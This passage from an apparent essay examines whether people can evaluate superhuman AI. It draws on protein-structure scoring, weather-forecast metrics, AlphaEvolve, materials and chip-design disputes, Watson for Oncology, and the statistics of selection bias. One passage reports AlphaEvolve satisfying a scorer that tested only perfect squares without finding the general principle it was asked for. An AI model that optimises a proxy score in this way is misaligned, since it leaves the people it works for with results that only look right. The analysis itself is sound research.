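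Measuring the fit of a ligand raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, two predictions for the same enzyme both have a root mean square error of 2.5 Å. One scores 0.83 and the other 0.68 on how well they reproduce the contacts between ligand and protein. A chemist who wants to know which atoms touch would much prefer the first, but the root mean square error doesn't distinguish them.

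Predictions of complexes of several proteins improved greatly at CASP in 2022, then showed signs of a plateau in 2024. CASP's organisers call immune complexes, such as an antibody bound to its target, a major failure area for deep learning. For RNA and DNA, the new methods were usually no better than older ones, and both failed badly without a similar known structure. Many proteins also change shape as they work, and CASP has been expanding its tests of whether a method can predict all of a protein's shapes.

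The 2026 round made immune complexes a separate category. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a Xinhua article by 毛 and 杨 (2026), reports that a Chinese team took first place there and in several other categories, including single proteins. It gives rankings but no accuracy figures. A team can rank first in a category where every entry is poor, so the result doesn't show that anyone has solved the problem.

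### Blurred storms

The trouble with RMSE shows up in a small example. Ten towns lie in a row along a coast. A storm drops 40 mm of rain on town 6 and none on the others. Three forecasters had predicted the following:

| Forecast | Town 4 | Town 5 | Town 6 | Town 7 | Other towns | RMSE (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, one town off | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.9 |
| No storm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.6 |
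| Blurred storm | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 11.0 |

The forecaster who predicted the storm but placed it one town off gets the worst score, because she is penalized once for the 40 mm that didn't fall on town 5 and again for the 40 mm that fell on town 6. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

Blurring also gives the best expected score before anyone knows where the storm will land. Suppose a 40 mm storm is equally likely to hit any one of towns 4 to 7. A forecaster who picks one town has a one-in-four chance of a perfect score and otherwise has a total squared error of 3,200, for an average of 2,400. Wherever the storm lands, forecasting no storm gives a total of 1,600, and forecasting 10 mm for all four towns gives 1,200. In general, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, so a neural network trained to minimise squared error will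 learn to blur, and to blur more at longer range, where more outcomes are possible. If these towns issue flood warnings at 25 mm, the blurred forecast never triggers one, although one town is certain to get 40 mm.

An ensemble can avoid the problem. If four forecasts each put a 40 mm storm over a different town, the ensemble would give each town a 25% chance of flooding.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies. AI models were generally better than physics models at predicting a tropical cyclone's path and worse at predicting its strength. In one study of atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to the American west coast, the AI model Aurora had strong RMSE scores but was the worst at detecting the rivers. This may be partly due to the detection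 software, which researchers designed for the output of physics models.

### Record heat, cold and wind

AI models learn from past weather, so an event beyond anything in the archive is a hard test for them. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found the highest and lowest values for each point on the map and calendar month in the training years, 1979 to 2017, then looked for cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke those records. For 2020 alone, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though neighbouring points in the same heatwave count separately.

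Across all days, the AI models mostly beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics model, but on record-breaking weather HRES beat every AI model at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft limit.

Scoring only the days when a record was broken ignores false alarms, so a forecaster who predicted a record every day would score well. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To guard against it, Zhang and colleagues ran a second test on cases in which the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES still scored best.

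Zhang's later paper with Biegert and colleagues, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), compared three AI models with HRES on the weather of 2022 using several scores. HRES tended to win on scores that counted only the days with records, while the AI models generally won on scores that also counted false alarms. The AI models missed too many records. HRES forecast records more often but lost most of its points to false alarms.

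The alternative scores aren't neutral either. One of them, a version of squared error that covers only values beyond the record, penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. If the record is 35 degrees, a forecast of 36 on a day that reaches 34 gets 3 penalty points, while a forecast of 34 on a day that reaches 36 gets 1. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) instead corrects each model's systematic errors before scoring it. After correction, the AI models GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

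The most direct challenge came in October 2026, when Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the earlier comparison was unfair, because a single AI forecast is an average of possible outcomes while HRES simulates one of them. They compared ensembles instead, on the heat extremes of 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than anything in the physics ensemble. The figure was 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted too many records.

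They also found that the datasets used as ground truth often disagreed about which cases broke records. ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking cases for 2022, and the analysis from which HRES starts its forecasts contained 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. When the forecasts were scored against ERA5, the AI models' lead shrank, and the physics ensemble did better on some measures. The AI models did better again when scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's probabilities for record heat scored 10% better than the physics ensemble's at three days and 19% better at three and a half.

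AI ensembles probably now forecast record heat better than physics models do, though the evidence covers only one year. It is still unclear which forecasts record cold and wind better, because the evidence against AI there comes from models that make single forecasts. Messori and colleagues judge that physics models remain ahead on records overall, but note that almost every published test has used single-forecast models trained to minimize squared error.

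No formula can settle how much a missed record matters compared with a false alarm. Messori and colleagues describe an economic comparison in which HRES was worth more to users who could protect themselves cheaply, because it caught more extremes. ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, was worth more to users whose protection was expensive, because it raised fewer false alarms. A town that only has to open a cooling centre and one that has to evacuate a hospital could reasonably prefer different models.

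### Whether measurable fields correct themselves

Someone who trusts the record can reply that researchers found each of these gaps by measuring more in the same field, and that this is how good evaluation works. The Go result even resembles Leike's plan for assisted checking, in which a machine finds a flaw that people have missed and people can then confirm it.

The corrections took from a few weeks to several years. KataGo came out in 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals used it for about three years before Wang and colleagues published their attack. They knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before. Some of AlphaFold 2's limits were obvious in the 2020 CASP round itself, when parts of larger complexes were among its worst results. CASP began scoring ligands again two years later. The preprint *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang,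 Fischer and colleagues, 2025) first reported the weakness on record weather in August 2025, about two years after GraphCast. The challenge from Wessel and colleagues followed 14 months later.

Weaknesses were often easier to find than to fix. Attacks had beaten all three Go defences by mid-2024, and immune complexes were still a weak area in that year's CASP, four years after AlphaFold 2's success.

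The reply also depends on researchers being able to test the wider question independently, as well as the narrow one. In all three fields they could, by playing out the game, crystallising the protein with the drug in it or reading the thermometers. Someone also had to look for weaknesses, since KataGo's rating gave no sign of any. The three-year wait in Go is a poor guide to how long other weaknesses might last, because it describes only one that was eventually found.

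## How the problems came to be chosen

The rival explanation is that the record looks clean because researchers chose problems that could be scored. The evidence on this includes developers' descriptions of how they pick problems and other researchers' counts of what scientists who use AI end up studying.

Whether results could be scored may have shaped the record at three points. A laboratory may choose a problem because it can score the results. Its developers may need the score to train the system. Once the system works, people need the score to show that it is better than the best humans. A problem can pass one of these points and fail at another. IBM, for example, built a system to recommend cancer treatments although nobody had a quick way to tell whether its advice was good.

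### Choosing a problem

The plainest testimony comes from Hassabis. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika published in the journal *Dædalus*, he lists three things that his laboratory looks for:

1. A huge space of possibilities, too large to search by trying each one. Hassabis puts the number of shapes an average protein could take at about 10^300, and the number of positions in Go at 10^170.
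2. Enough data to learn the layout of that space, or a simulator that can generate more. Ideally there are both.
3. A clear objective to minimise or maximise. In a game this is winning, or the score. In nature it might be free energy, which is at its lowest when a molecule has settled into its stable shape.

Hassabis adds that solving the problem should have a huge impact. He then mentions fusion, weather, materials design and fundamental mathematics, and says that "all of the problems we try to work on have those characteristics." He may have meant only impact, which he had just been discussing. But he introduced the three conditions as his laboratory's way of deciding whether a problem suits today's AI, and a problem with no clear objective would fail that test.

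The conditions do not fit the four fields equally well.

| Field | Huge space to search | Data or simulator | Clear objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Yes | The rules, which let a program play itself | Win |
| Protein structure | Yes | Decades of measured structures | Match the measured shape |
| Algorithms | Yes | Algebra, which lets a computer check any candidate | Use the fewest multiplications |
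| Weather | Hardly, since the models calculate the next state directly | Decades of archived weather | Make the smallest error |

The second and third conditions hold in every case, and they are hard to separate. GraphCast was trained on and scored against data from the same weather archive. A field with plenty of good records of what happened tends to have both data for training a system and outcomes for checking its answers.

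Hassabis's account covers much of the record because his company built AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaFold, AlphaTensor, AlphaEvolve, GraphCast and GenCast. It does not cover Deep Blue or the European weather centre's own models. He was also speaking ten years after the match with Lee Sedol, when it was easy to see what the successes had in common.

The AlphaEvolve paper has the advantage of being a contemporary account of one system. Novikov and colleagues say that the user must supply a function that automatically scores each proposed solution. They call this a key advantage, but also a limitation because it rules out tasks that need manual experiments. They worked on problems in mathematics, computer science and the running of Google's computers because these can usually be scored automatically.

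The kissing number problem shows how well some mathematics suits this arrangement. It asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. For coins on a table, the answer is six. If each coin has a radius of 1, the centres of neighbouring coins in a ring of six are 2 apart, so the coins just touch. In a ring of seven, the centres would be only 1.74 apart, so the coins would overlap. In 11 dimensions nobody knows the answer, but a proposed placement can be checked with the same arithmetic on longer lists of numbers. AlphaEvolve found a placement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

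Even then, people had to do a lot of work before the system could start. Most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical discoveries were on problems suggested by two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to formulate them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that simply asking for something, such as a better lower bound on the kissing number in 24 dimensions, often did not lead the system to a good solution. The experts spent many months learning which problem statements and rewards worked. A problem therefore needed both a score and an expert willing to reformulate it around that score.

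### Training on the score

Developers have a practical reason to prefer problems with a score. A system can't surpass experts just by copying them, as AlphaGo's early training showed, so to go further it needs another way to learn which of its attempts were better, such as a score.

A system trained this way gets good at what the score covers, which may be less than its developers asked for. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that researchers told AlphaEvolve to find a construction that worked for every whole number n, but scored it only on perfect squares. It found the best possible construction for every perfect square, but sometimes it found a working program without identifying the principle behind it. When the researchers ran one such program on other values of n, its constructions were optimal for only some of them.

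Novikov and colleagues describe a way to partly avoid needing a formula. A user who wants a simple program but can't define simplicity can have a language model grade each candidate for it. AlphaEvolve can then improve on almost anything a model can grade, but the grade is only a proxy because it comes from another model.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states that systems like AlphaEvolve can reach only the parts of science that have evaluators, such as algorithms, proofs, code, compilers and benchmarks. The AI researcher Jason Wei has proposed a broader "verifier's law" along the same lines. If they are right, fields without measures may lack superhuman systems partly because developers had no way to build them, and not just because of gaps in reporting.

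### Recognising the result

The last point is closer to logic than to history. Where there is no measure, nobody can establish that a system is superhuman.

Suppose a program gave finance ministers better advice than any living economist. Economists would disagree about its advice, as they do about each other's. Each policy would run once, in one country, and nobody would see what the alternative would have done. The program would never enter the record, and neither would one that gave terrible but convincing advice. The record has no entries from this kind of work, and would have none however good or bad AI systems were at it.

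Hassabis has described two ways he would recognise true creativity in a machine. One is for it to produce a new mathematical conjecture that mathematicians agree is deeply meaningful, a test that would depend on expert opinion. The other is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. That test would have a clear result, but only because physicists already know the answer.

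### Donoho's common task framework

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, has made a claim about machine learning as a whole that goes well beyond one laboratory's habits. Donoho (2017), in *50 Years of Data Science*, credits the field's success to what the linguist Mark Liberman called the common task framework. It has three ingredients:

- a public set of training data, in which each example comes with its correct label
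- competitors who all try to learn a rule for predicting the labels
- a referee who runs each competitor's rule on hidden test data and reports the score automatically

CASP works in much the same way, with the public protein database as the training data and unpublished structures as the hidden test.

Donoho takes the history from Liberman. In the 1960s, the US government asked John Pierce, a Bell Labs engineer, to assess its spending on machine translation. Pierce thought the field was prone to "glamor and deceit" because researchers admired theories of language and paid too little attention to how well their systems translated. His assessment ended nearly all American funding for decades. Machine translation recovered after researchers at IBM obtained Canadian government documents in both English and French, which gave them examples to learn from and correct answers to compare with. By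 the late 1980s, DARPA, the American defence research agency, had adopted the framework for translation. It later did the same for fingerprint recognition, speaker identification and reading printed text.

Liberman found that error rates under the framework tend to fall by a fixed percentage each year until they reach a floor set by the task and the quality of the data. An error rate of 20% that fell by a tenth every year would reach about 10.6% after six years. Most of the decline comes from small improvements, which researchers can recognise only because they share a score, and they celebrate gains as small as 1%.

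Donoho concludes that the fields where machine learning has succeeded "are essentially those fields where CTF has been applied systematically" (CTF is the common task framework). This fits the rival reading well, but it is a well-informed statistician's observation, not a count. The claim is also somewhat circular. Success in machine learning usually means a good score on a shared task, so a field without shared tasks had no accepted way to show that it had succeeded.

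The game-playing systems fit Donoho's pattern only loosely. AlphaZero learned by playing itself and needed no public training data, but the rules of each game allowed automatic scoring. Automatic scoring is the feature that Donoho's examples share with the four fields.

Six years later, in *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023), he went further and argued that the framework causes progress. He now names three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun at once, and competitive challenges. Progress seems notably slower, he writes, in fields with only one or two of them. He thinks many of the striking improvements would have come even if deep learning had never taken off, because challenges had already taken machines from poor to human-level performance at recognizing faces, fingerprints and voices, using older techniques. His causal claim is hard to test against the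 alternative that some problems are simply easier, both to solve and to turn into competitions.

Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method*, a guide for science funders, uses the same framework to explain why chemistry, materials science and climate science haven't had an AlphaFold. The main reason it gives is money. Experts estimate that recreating the public protein database would cost $15 billion, and because a shared dataset benefits everyone in a field, no single team has much reason to pay for it. The guide also warns that researchers may not know at the start which objective would lead to something useful. On this account, proteins were a good choice because crystallographers had spent decades and billions of dollars collecting the data, and a different history of funding might have produced a different record.

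### A count of 41 million papers

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure how AI affects the choice of topics. It covers 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model read their titles and abstracts and identified 310,957 (0.75%) that used AI. The researchers checked a sample of its choices against expert judgement, and it had an F1 score of 0.875. Missed papers and false alarms both lower this score, and a perfect score is 1.

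To compare breadth, the researchers used another model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from the same discipline, found the centre of each batch, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

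Hao and colleagues then looked for what might explain where AI work went. A topic's popularity, earlier citation impact and funding priority had almost nothing to do with it. Data availability did seem to matter, and AI work went disproportionately to data-rich areas. Hao and colleagues expect questions about the origins of natural phenomena to be among those left behind, because data on them are necessarily scarce.

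Scientists also have a personal incentive to choose problems where AI works. Those who used it published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues think this probably comes from better predictions and higher scores on recognised benchmarks.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not mean that science as a whole covers 4.63% less than it used to. It also does not show that AI caused the narrowing. Scientists in data-rich areas may have been the first to find AI useful. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause even for the effect on individual careers, although the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early records. Papers that use the same AI methods may also be closer together in the 768-dimensional space partly because their abstracts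 share a vocabulary.

In any case, the study is indirect evidence about the record. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, the fields the algorithm results belong to. Much of the AI it counts is routine statistical software, such as support vector machines, and few of the papers claim that their AI outperformed people. A topic can also have plenty of data but no clear right answer, as hospital records do when doctors disagree about the diagnosis. Still, the study suggests that researchers far beyond Google DeepMind are drawn to problems with plentiful data.

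### The McNamara fallacy

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the most critical version of the argument in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They say that the choice of problems in AI-driven science is influenced by the McNamara fallacy, named after the American defence secretary who tried to manage the Vietnam War by numbers. People who commit the fallacy measure what is easy to measure, disregard what they cannot quantify, presume that it is unimportant, and finally declare that it does not exist.

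Their main example is the search for a solid material to replace the liquid inside a battery. An AI system can propose materials that conduct ions well, because conductivity is a number it can maximise. A usable battery material must also be stable where it meets the electrodes, practical to make in bulk and preferably recyclable. Someone has to judge which of these requirements is holding the field back, and the system starts from that choice. Bisht and colleagues describe AI in science as "almost entirely technology-push", meaning that researchers start with a powerful tool and look for problems that suit it.

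Their complaint is about natural science, where checking is slow and partial and its results need interpreting. They exempt mathematics, where a proof checker gives a result within seconds. They also treat the narrowing found by Hao and colleagues as an effect of AI, though that study does not establish that AI caused it.

The evidence supports the early steps of the fallacy better than the later ones. Developers do prefer problems they can quantify, but it is much less clear that they assume the rest are unimportant. Hassabis calls asking the right question the hardest part of science, and says that AI systems don't yet have the creativity for it. Someone can work on the measurable part of a subject while knowing that it is only a part. Readers of the results are more at risk of making that assumption, because they see a list of successes and not the questions nobody worked on.

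### Attempts outside the record

If researchers had tried only measurable problems, the attempts that failed or ended in dispute should all have had good measures. Some did. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, all with exact scores. It beat the best known construction on about 20% of them, matched it on about 75%, and did worse on roughly 5%. A perfect measure and a strong system therefore failed to produce a new record on most of the problems, although many of the ties were probably on problems where no better construction was possible. In CASP, AI methods have done poorly on immune complexes and RNA, although assessors can score those predictions too.

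The record suffers from survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from seeing only the cases that passed some test. Donoho estimates that thousands of machine-learning challenges have taken place, but people who argue from the record cite only a handful. He also notes that even a winning algorithm may go unused. The team that best predicted Netflix customers' film choices won a $1 million prize, but Netflix never used its algorithm.

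Materials design, one of the problems on Hassabis's list, had a clear objective, but doing well on it turned out not to merit celebration. In 2023 DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found hundreds of thousands of new stable crystals, based on each crystal's calculated energy. Bisht and colleagues note that such a calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability, while trying to make the material can take months.

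In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024), the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the claims and, according to their summary, found scant evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Silicon Republic reported that they looked at the first 250 entries in one of the listings and objected that many relied on metal ions arranging themselves in an order unlikely in the real world. The Stack quotes their view that the 384,870 compositions "cannot yet be regarded as materials", because nobody had shown that any of them did anything.

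A sample of 250 is tiny beside that total, and the first entries in a list are not a random sample. According to 404 Media, Cheetham and Seshadri thought that there must be some strikingly new compounds among the rest and that the underlying approach was sound. The same outlet wrote that another outside group disputed a related paper from Berkeley, which reported that a robot laboratory had made new materials in 17 days. In September 2024, Latitude Media's *The case for using AI to refine existing materials* said that AI had yet to discover a deployable new material, and cited a DeepMind researcher, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who thought it might do better at improving known ones. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, blame scarce data and the difficulty of making the compounds.

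In chip design, researchers disagreed about which method had done better, even though every quantity in the dispute was a number. Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that a program trained by trial and error could lay out the blocks of a computer chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. The program learned from a proxy score that combined estimated wire length, congestion and density. Andrew Kahng, a chip-design specialist at the University of California, San Diego, and his colleagues rebuilt the method and found that older software often did better. Google's team replied that the rebuilt version had skipped the training on earlier chips and used too little computing power. Much of the original comparison used Google's private designs, so outsiders could not repeat it.

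IBM's Watson for Oncology departed further from the record's pattern, because its makers had no good score to begin with. IBM trained it with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, to recommend treatments. Researchers mostly tested it by how often it agreed with local specialists, and in one Indian study it agreed in 93% of breast cancer cases. Like predicting experts' moves in Go, this test can't show that a system is better than the experts, and a better system would lose marks for disagreeing with them. The measure that mattered was whether patients lived longer, which takes years and a large trial to find out. In 2018 journalists published internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations.

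The evidence suggests that developers strongly prefer problems with a clear score and usually need the score to get past human level. Watson shows that companies also attempt work that nobody can score well. But an attempt enters the record of superhuman AI only if it succeeds by a measure that outsiders accept, so failures, and successes that nobody can establish, never become famous cases.

Critics found the weak points in the disputed cases, which is some reason to think evaluation will keep pace with AI, but they were checking work below their own level. Cheetham and Seshadri were better at solid-state chemistry than the system whose output they were reading, and the doctors who objected to Watson's advice were better at choosing cancer treatments than Watson was.

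## What a selected record can show

Developers preferred problems with a clear score, and a success had to be scored to become famous. This weakens the record as evidence that evaluation keeps pace with AI capabilities. Basic probability theory gives the size of this effect for any assumed strength of the preference.

### Eddington's net

In 1939 the astronomer Arthur Eddington illustrated selection effects with a story about a scientist who studies fish, in a passage reproduced on the University of St Andrews' MacTutor website. The scientist casts a net, looks over the catch and concludes that no sea-creature is less than two inches long and that all sea-creatures have gills. Both conclusions are true of everything in the net. An onlooker objects that the sea has plenty of smaller creatures that the net can't catch. The scientist replies that they are outside his subject, since "what my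 net can't catch isn't fish".

Eddington was describing physics, and the net stood for our senses and instruments. He had some sympathy for the scientist, whose conclusion about length is true of the creatures he is talking about and wrong only as a claim about everything living in the sea.

The size of the holes in the net ruins the conclusion about length but has no obvious bearing on the one about gills. The conclusion about gills is false for another reason, which is that whales have no gills and his net would not have held a whale. The same catch can therefore be a bad sample for one question and a tolerable one for another.

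A longer transcription, *From The Philosophy of Physical Science by Arthur Stanley Eddington* (2013), includes a second onlooker, who points out that the scientist could have reached his conclusion by examining the net. Similarly, a system counts as superhuman only if it is better than humans by a stated measure, so someone who knew this definition but had never heard of AlphaGo could have predicted that every system on the list would have a measure.

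### Sober's likelihoods

The philosopher Elliott Sober restates Eddington's point in terms of likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. An observation favours whichever of two hypotheses makes it more probable, and the ratio of their likelihoods measures how strongly.

Suppose one hypothesis is that every fish in a lake is large and the other is that half of them are. A net that catches fish of all sizes brings up five, all large. The probability of this is 1 under the first hypothesis and (½)⁵, or 1/32, under the second, so the likelihood ratio is 32, which is fairly strong evidence that every fish is large. If the net can only hold large fish, the probability is 1 under both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 and the catch is not evidence for either. This assumes, as Sober does, that the net will fill either way.

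A selection effect is a change in how well observations distinguish between hypotheses, caused by a change in how people come to make those observations. *Discrimination-Conduciveness and Observation Selection Effects* gives roughly this definition and adds that selection effects come in degrees. In the lake example, swapping one net for the other lowered the ratio from 32 down to 1. A net that let most, but not all, of the small fish escape would have produced a ratio in between.

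Philosophers disagree about how much to include in the calculation. Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, points out that "the net brought up a large fish" is itself a fact about how the fishing went. If the calculation includes that fact, a large fish was certain under every hypothesis, even with a fine net, and by the same reasoning nothing would ever be evidence for anything. Kotzen concludes that the usual way of correcting for selection needs replacing, though he agrees that with the large-holed net the catch is worthless as evidence about the lake.

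Critics of the record can make the same mistake. They can't argue that the four fields were bound to be ones people could evaluate, given that people evaluated them. They need a rule that was in force before anyone looked, as the size of the holes was. Kotzen describes a stricter approach, proposed by the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg, that allows only facts about what one could not have observed. One such fact is that a system nobody could score could not have entered the record.

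*Tour III Auditing* (2018), a book chapter on selection in statistics, begins with two rules that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought people broke very frequently. The sample must be random, and people must not use the sample to choose which characteristic to study. The track-record argument breaks both rules, because its four fields are not a random sample and people noticed clean scoring by looking at successes they already had. Any four successes share many features. For example, DeepMind built a leading system in each of these fields, but it doesn't follow that superhuman AI will always come from a company based in London.

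### Related biases

Several better-known errors involve selection, and they go wrong at different points.

The standard example of **survivorship bias** comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied bullet holes in American aircraft that returned from missions in the Second World War. In the usual telling, officers wanted to add armour where there were the most holes. Wald recommended armouring the places with few holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back.

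Selecting on the dependent variable means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed in 1990 how this had misled researchers studying economic growth. Several fast-growing countries had repressed their trade unions, and they inferred that repression helped growth. When Geddes included developing countries that had grown slowly, the relationship largely disappeared.

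**The streetlight effect** is the distortion that comes from searching where it is easiest to look. It is named after an old joke about a drunk who dropped his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

The streetlight effect best describes the record of superhuman AI, because developers mostly worked on tasks that had a score. But the record also has survivorship bias, since many of the attempts that failed were left out.

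### Four fields, three ways of choosing them

A domain is evaluable if people can still tell good output from bad once an AI system has surpassed them at producing it. Suppose that 90% of domains are evaluable under hypothesis G (for general) and 20% are under hypothesis L (for limited). These percentages are invented, and far enough apart that a decent sample should easily distinguish the two hypotheses. Four domains enter the record, and all four are evaluable.

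If the four were a random sample, the probability of this result under G would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.6561. Under L it would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.0016. The likelihood ratio would be about 410.

If only evaluable domains can enter, the probability is 1 under both hypotheses, and the ratio is 1.

In the intermediate case, suppose an evaluable domain is 20 times as likely to enter the record as one that is not. With 100 domains, this works like a lottery in which each evaluable domain holds 20 tickets and each of the others holds one.

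- Under G, the 90 evaluable domains hold 1,800 tickets and the other 10 hold 10. A winning ticket belongs to an evaluable domain 1,800 times out of 1,810, or 99.4% of the time.
- Under L, the 20 evaluable domains hold 400 tickets and the other 80 hold 80. A winning ticket belongs to an evaluable domain 400 times out of 480, or 83.3% of the time.

The probability that all four entries are evaluable is therefore 0.994⁴, about 0.978, under G and 0.833⁴, about 0.482, under L, so it is about twice as high under G. This assumes the pool of domains is so large that each draw leaves the odds unchanged.

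A person's odds after seeing the evidence are her odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio. If she thought G and L equally likely, she started with odds of 1 to 1, so a ratio of 410 gives odds of 410 to 1, or 99.8% confidence in G. A ratio of 2 gives 67%.

| How many times likelier an evaluable domain is to enter | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in G, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random sample) | 410 | 99.8% |
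| 2 | 65 | 98.5% |
| 5 | 9.6 | 91% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 54% |
| Only evaluable domains enter | 1 | 50% |

If favorable cases were twice as likely as unfavorable ones to enter the record, it would still keep most of its strength as evidence. A critic therefore needs to argue that the selection was strong, not just that some took place.

The starting odds matter too. A sceptic who began at 9 to 1 against G, or 10% confidence, would reach 98% after a random sample of four, but only 18% if the sample were selected with a twentyfold preference.

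Nobody knows how strong the preference is. Hao and colleagues' study of 41 million papers compared the range of topics in AI research with the range in other research, which doesn't measure the preference. For AlphaEvolve the preference was close to absolute, because the system can't run without an automatic score. If the record means only the cases in which a system surpassed people and the result was clearly scored, the preference is absolute by definition. A list of AI's famous achievements would be less strictly selected, but it would have to include chatbots, whose answers people often can't score cleanly, so not every entry would be evaluable.

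### Why four cases count for fewer

These calculations treat the four fields as independent evidence, so in a random sample each one multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. But the fields are related, so together they provide less evidence than four independent fields would, just as a pollster learns less about a country from four members of one family than from four strangers.

DeepMind built leading systems in all four domains, and Hassabis has described one set of conditions that his laboratory uses to recognise suitable problems. The methods are also related, since AlphaTensor descends from AlphaZero, and AlphaFold and GraphCast both learned from archives of past measurements. Similar people picked these domains for similar features, so if one is evaluable, the others probably are too, whether G or L is true.

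There is no exact way to say how many independent cases the four are worth. If they are worth two, the ratio for a random sample falls from 410 to about 20. If they are worth one, it falls to 4.5, which takes even odds to 82%. With the twentyfold preference as well, two cases give a ratio of 1.4 and one gives 1.2. (Part of the family resemblance may be the selection itself, so applying both corrections in full could count it twice.)

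Adding more games or matrix sizes would not help much, for the same reason. One clear case from an unrelated field, chosen by people with no interest in scoring, would help more than a dozen board games.

### What the record still shows

The record refutes the claim that people can never evaluate superhuman output. If no domain were evaluable, no selection process could produce even one evaluable case. Sober's assumption that the net fills under both hypotheses fails here, because a net can't fill with large fish if there are none. The claim may sound extreme, but it follows from the natural thought that judging a performance takes as much skill as giving it, which AlphaZero's games show is not true in general.

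These four domains show that superhuman AI can sometimes be measured well, but they are little evidence against the claim that it rarely can. If there were thousands of domains and only 1% were evaluable, developers with a strong preference for scores could still have found these four.

Selection also does less to weaken a narrower conclusion, that a measure that works on weak systems keeps working on superhuman ones. Kotzen discusses a case from the philosopher John Leslie, in which a prisoner faces a firing squad and finds himself alive after the shots. He could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to think that the squad meant to miss. The same reasoning is sound for some of the four fields. CASP committed to scoring protein predictions in 1994, long before anyone knew how well the scores would work on near-perfect predictions. The scores could have failed, and biologists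 would have noticed if they had. They mostly kept working, although errors in the measured structures had begun to matter.

The reasoning fails for someone who compiles a list of successes afterwards. If a thousand firing squads shot at random and a journalist interviewed the few survivors, she could infer nothing from their survival about what the squads intended.

Knowing about the failures would restore some of the record's value as evidence. Suppose, unrealistically, that developers chose what to attempt without considering scoring, and that outsiders knew about every attempt. If developers had attempted only four domains and all four were evaluable, the record would give the full ratio of 410. Each attempted domain that turned out not to be evaluable would divide the ratio by eight, because that outcome is eight times as probable under L (0.8) as under G (0.1).

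| Attempts at domains that were not evaluable | Likelihood ratio for G over L |
|---|---|
| 0 | 410 |
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 |

Three such attempts would wipe out the evidence from the four successes and tip it slightly towards L.

It is hard to decide which failures to count. CASP's assessors could tell that AI predicted immune complexes badly, so immune complexes belong with the evaluable domains, and counting them would raise the ratio by a factor of 4.5. IBM's Watson for Oncology belongs with the domains that are hard to evaluate, because nobody had a practical way to tell whether its advice was better than a good doctor's. Google's chip-design program and DeepMind's new crystals are harder to place, since critics did assess them, but slowly and with some dispute. Counting only Watson against G gives a ratio of 51. Counting all three gives 0.8, though these projects are also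 a selected sample because they happened to attract critics.

Medicine reduced a similar problem with unpublished drug trials by making companies register trials before they knew the results. If AI developers registered beforehand what each project was for and how they would judge its success, a count of this kind would be possible.

### The cases as evidence of a cause

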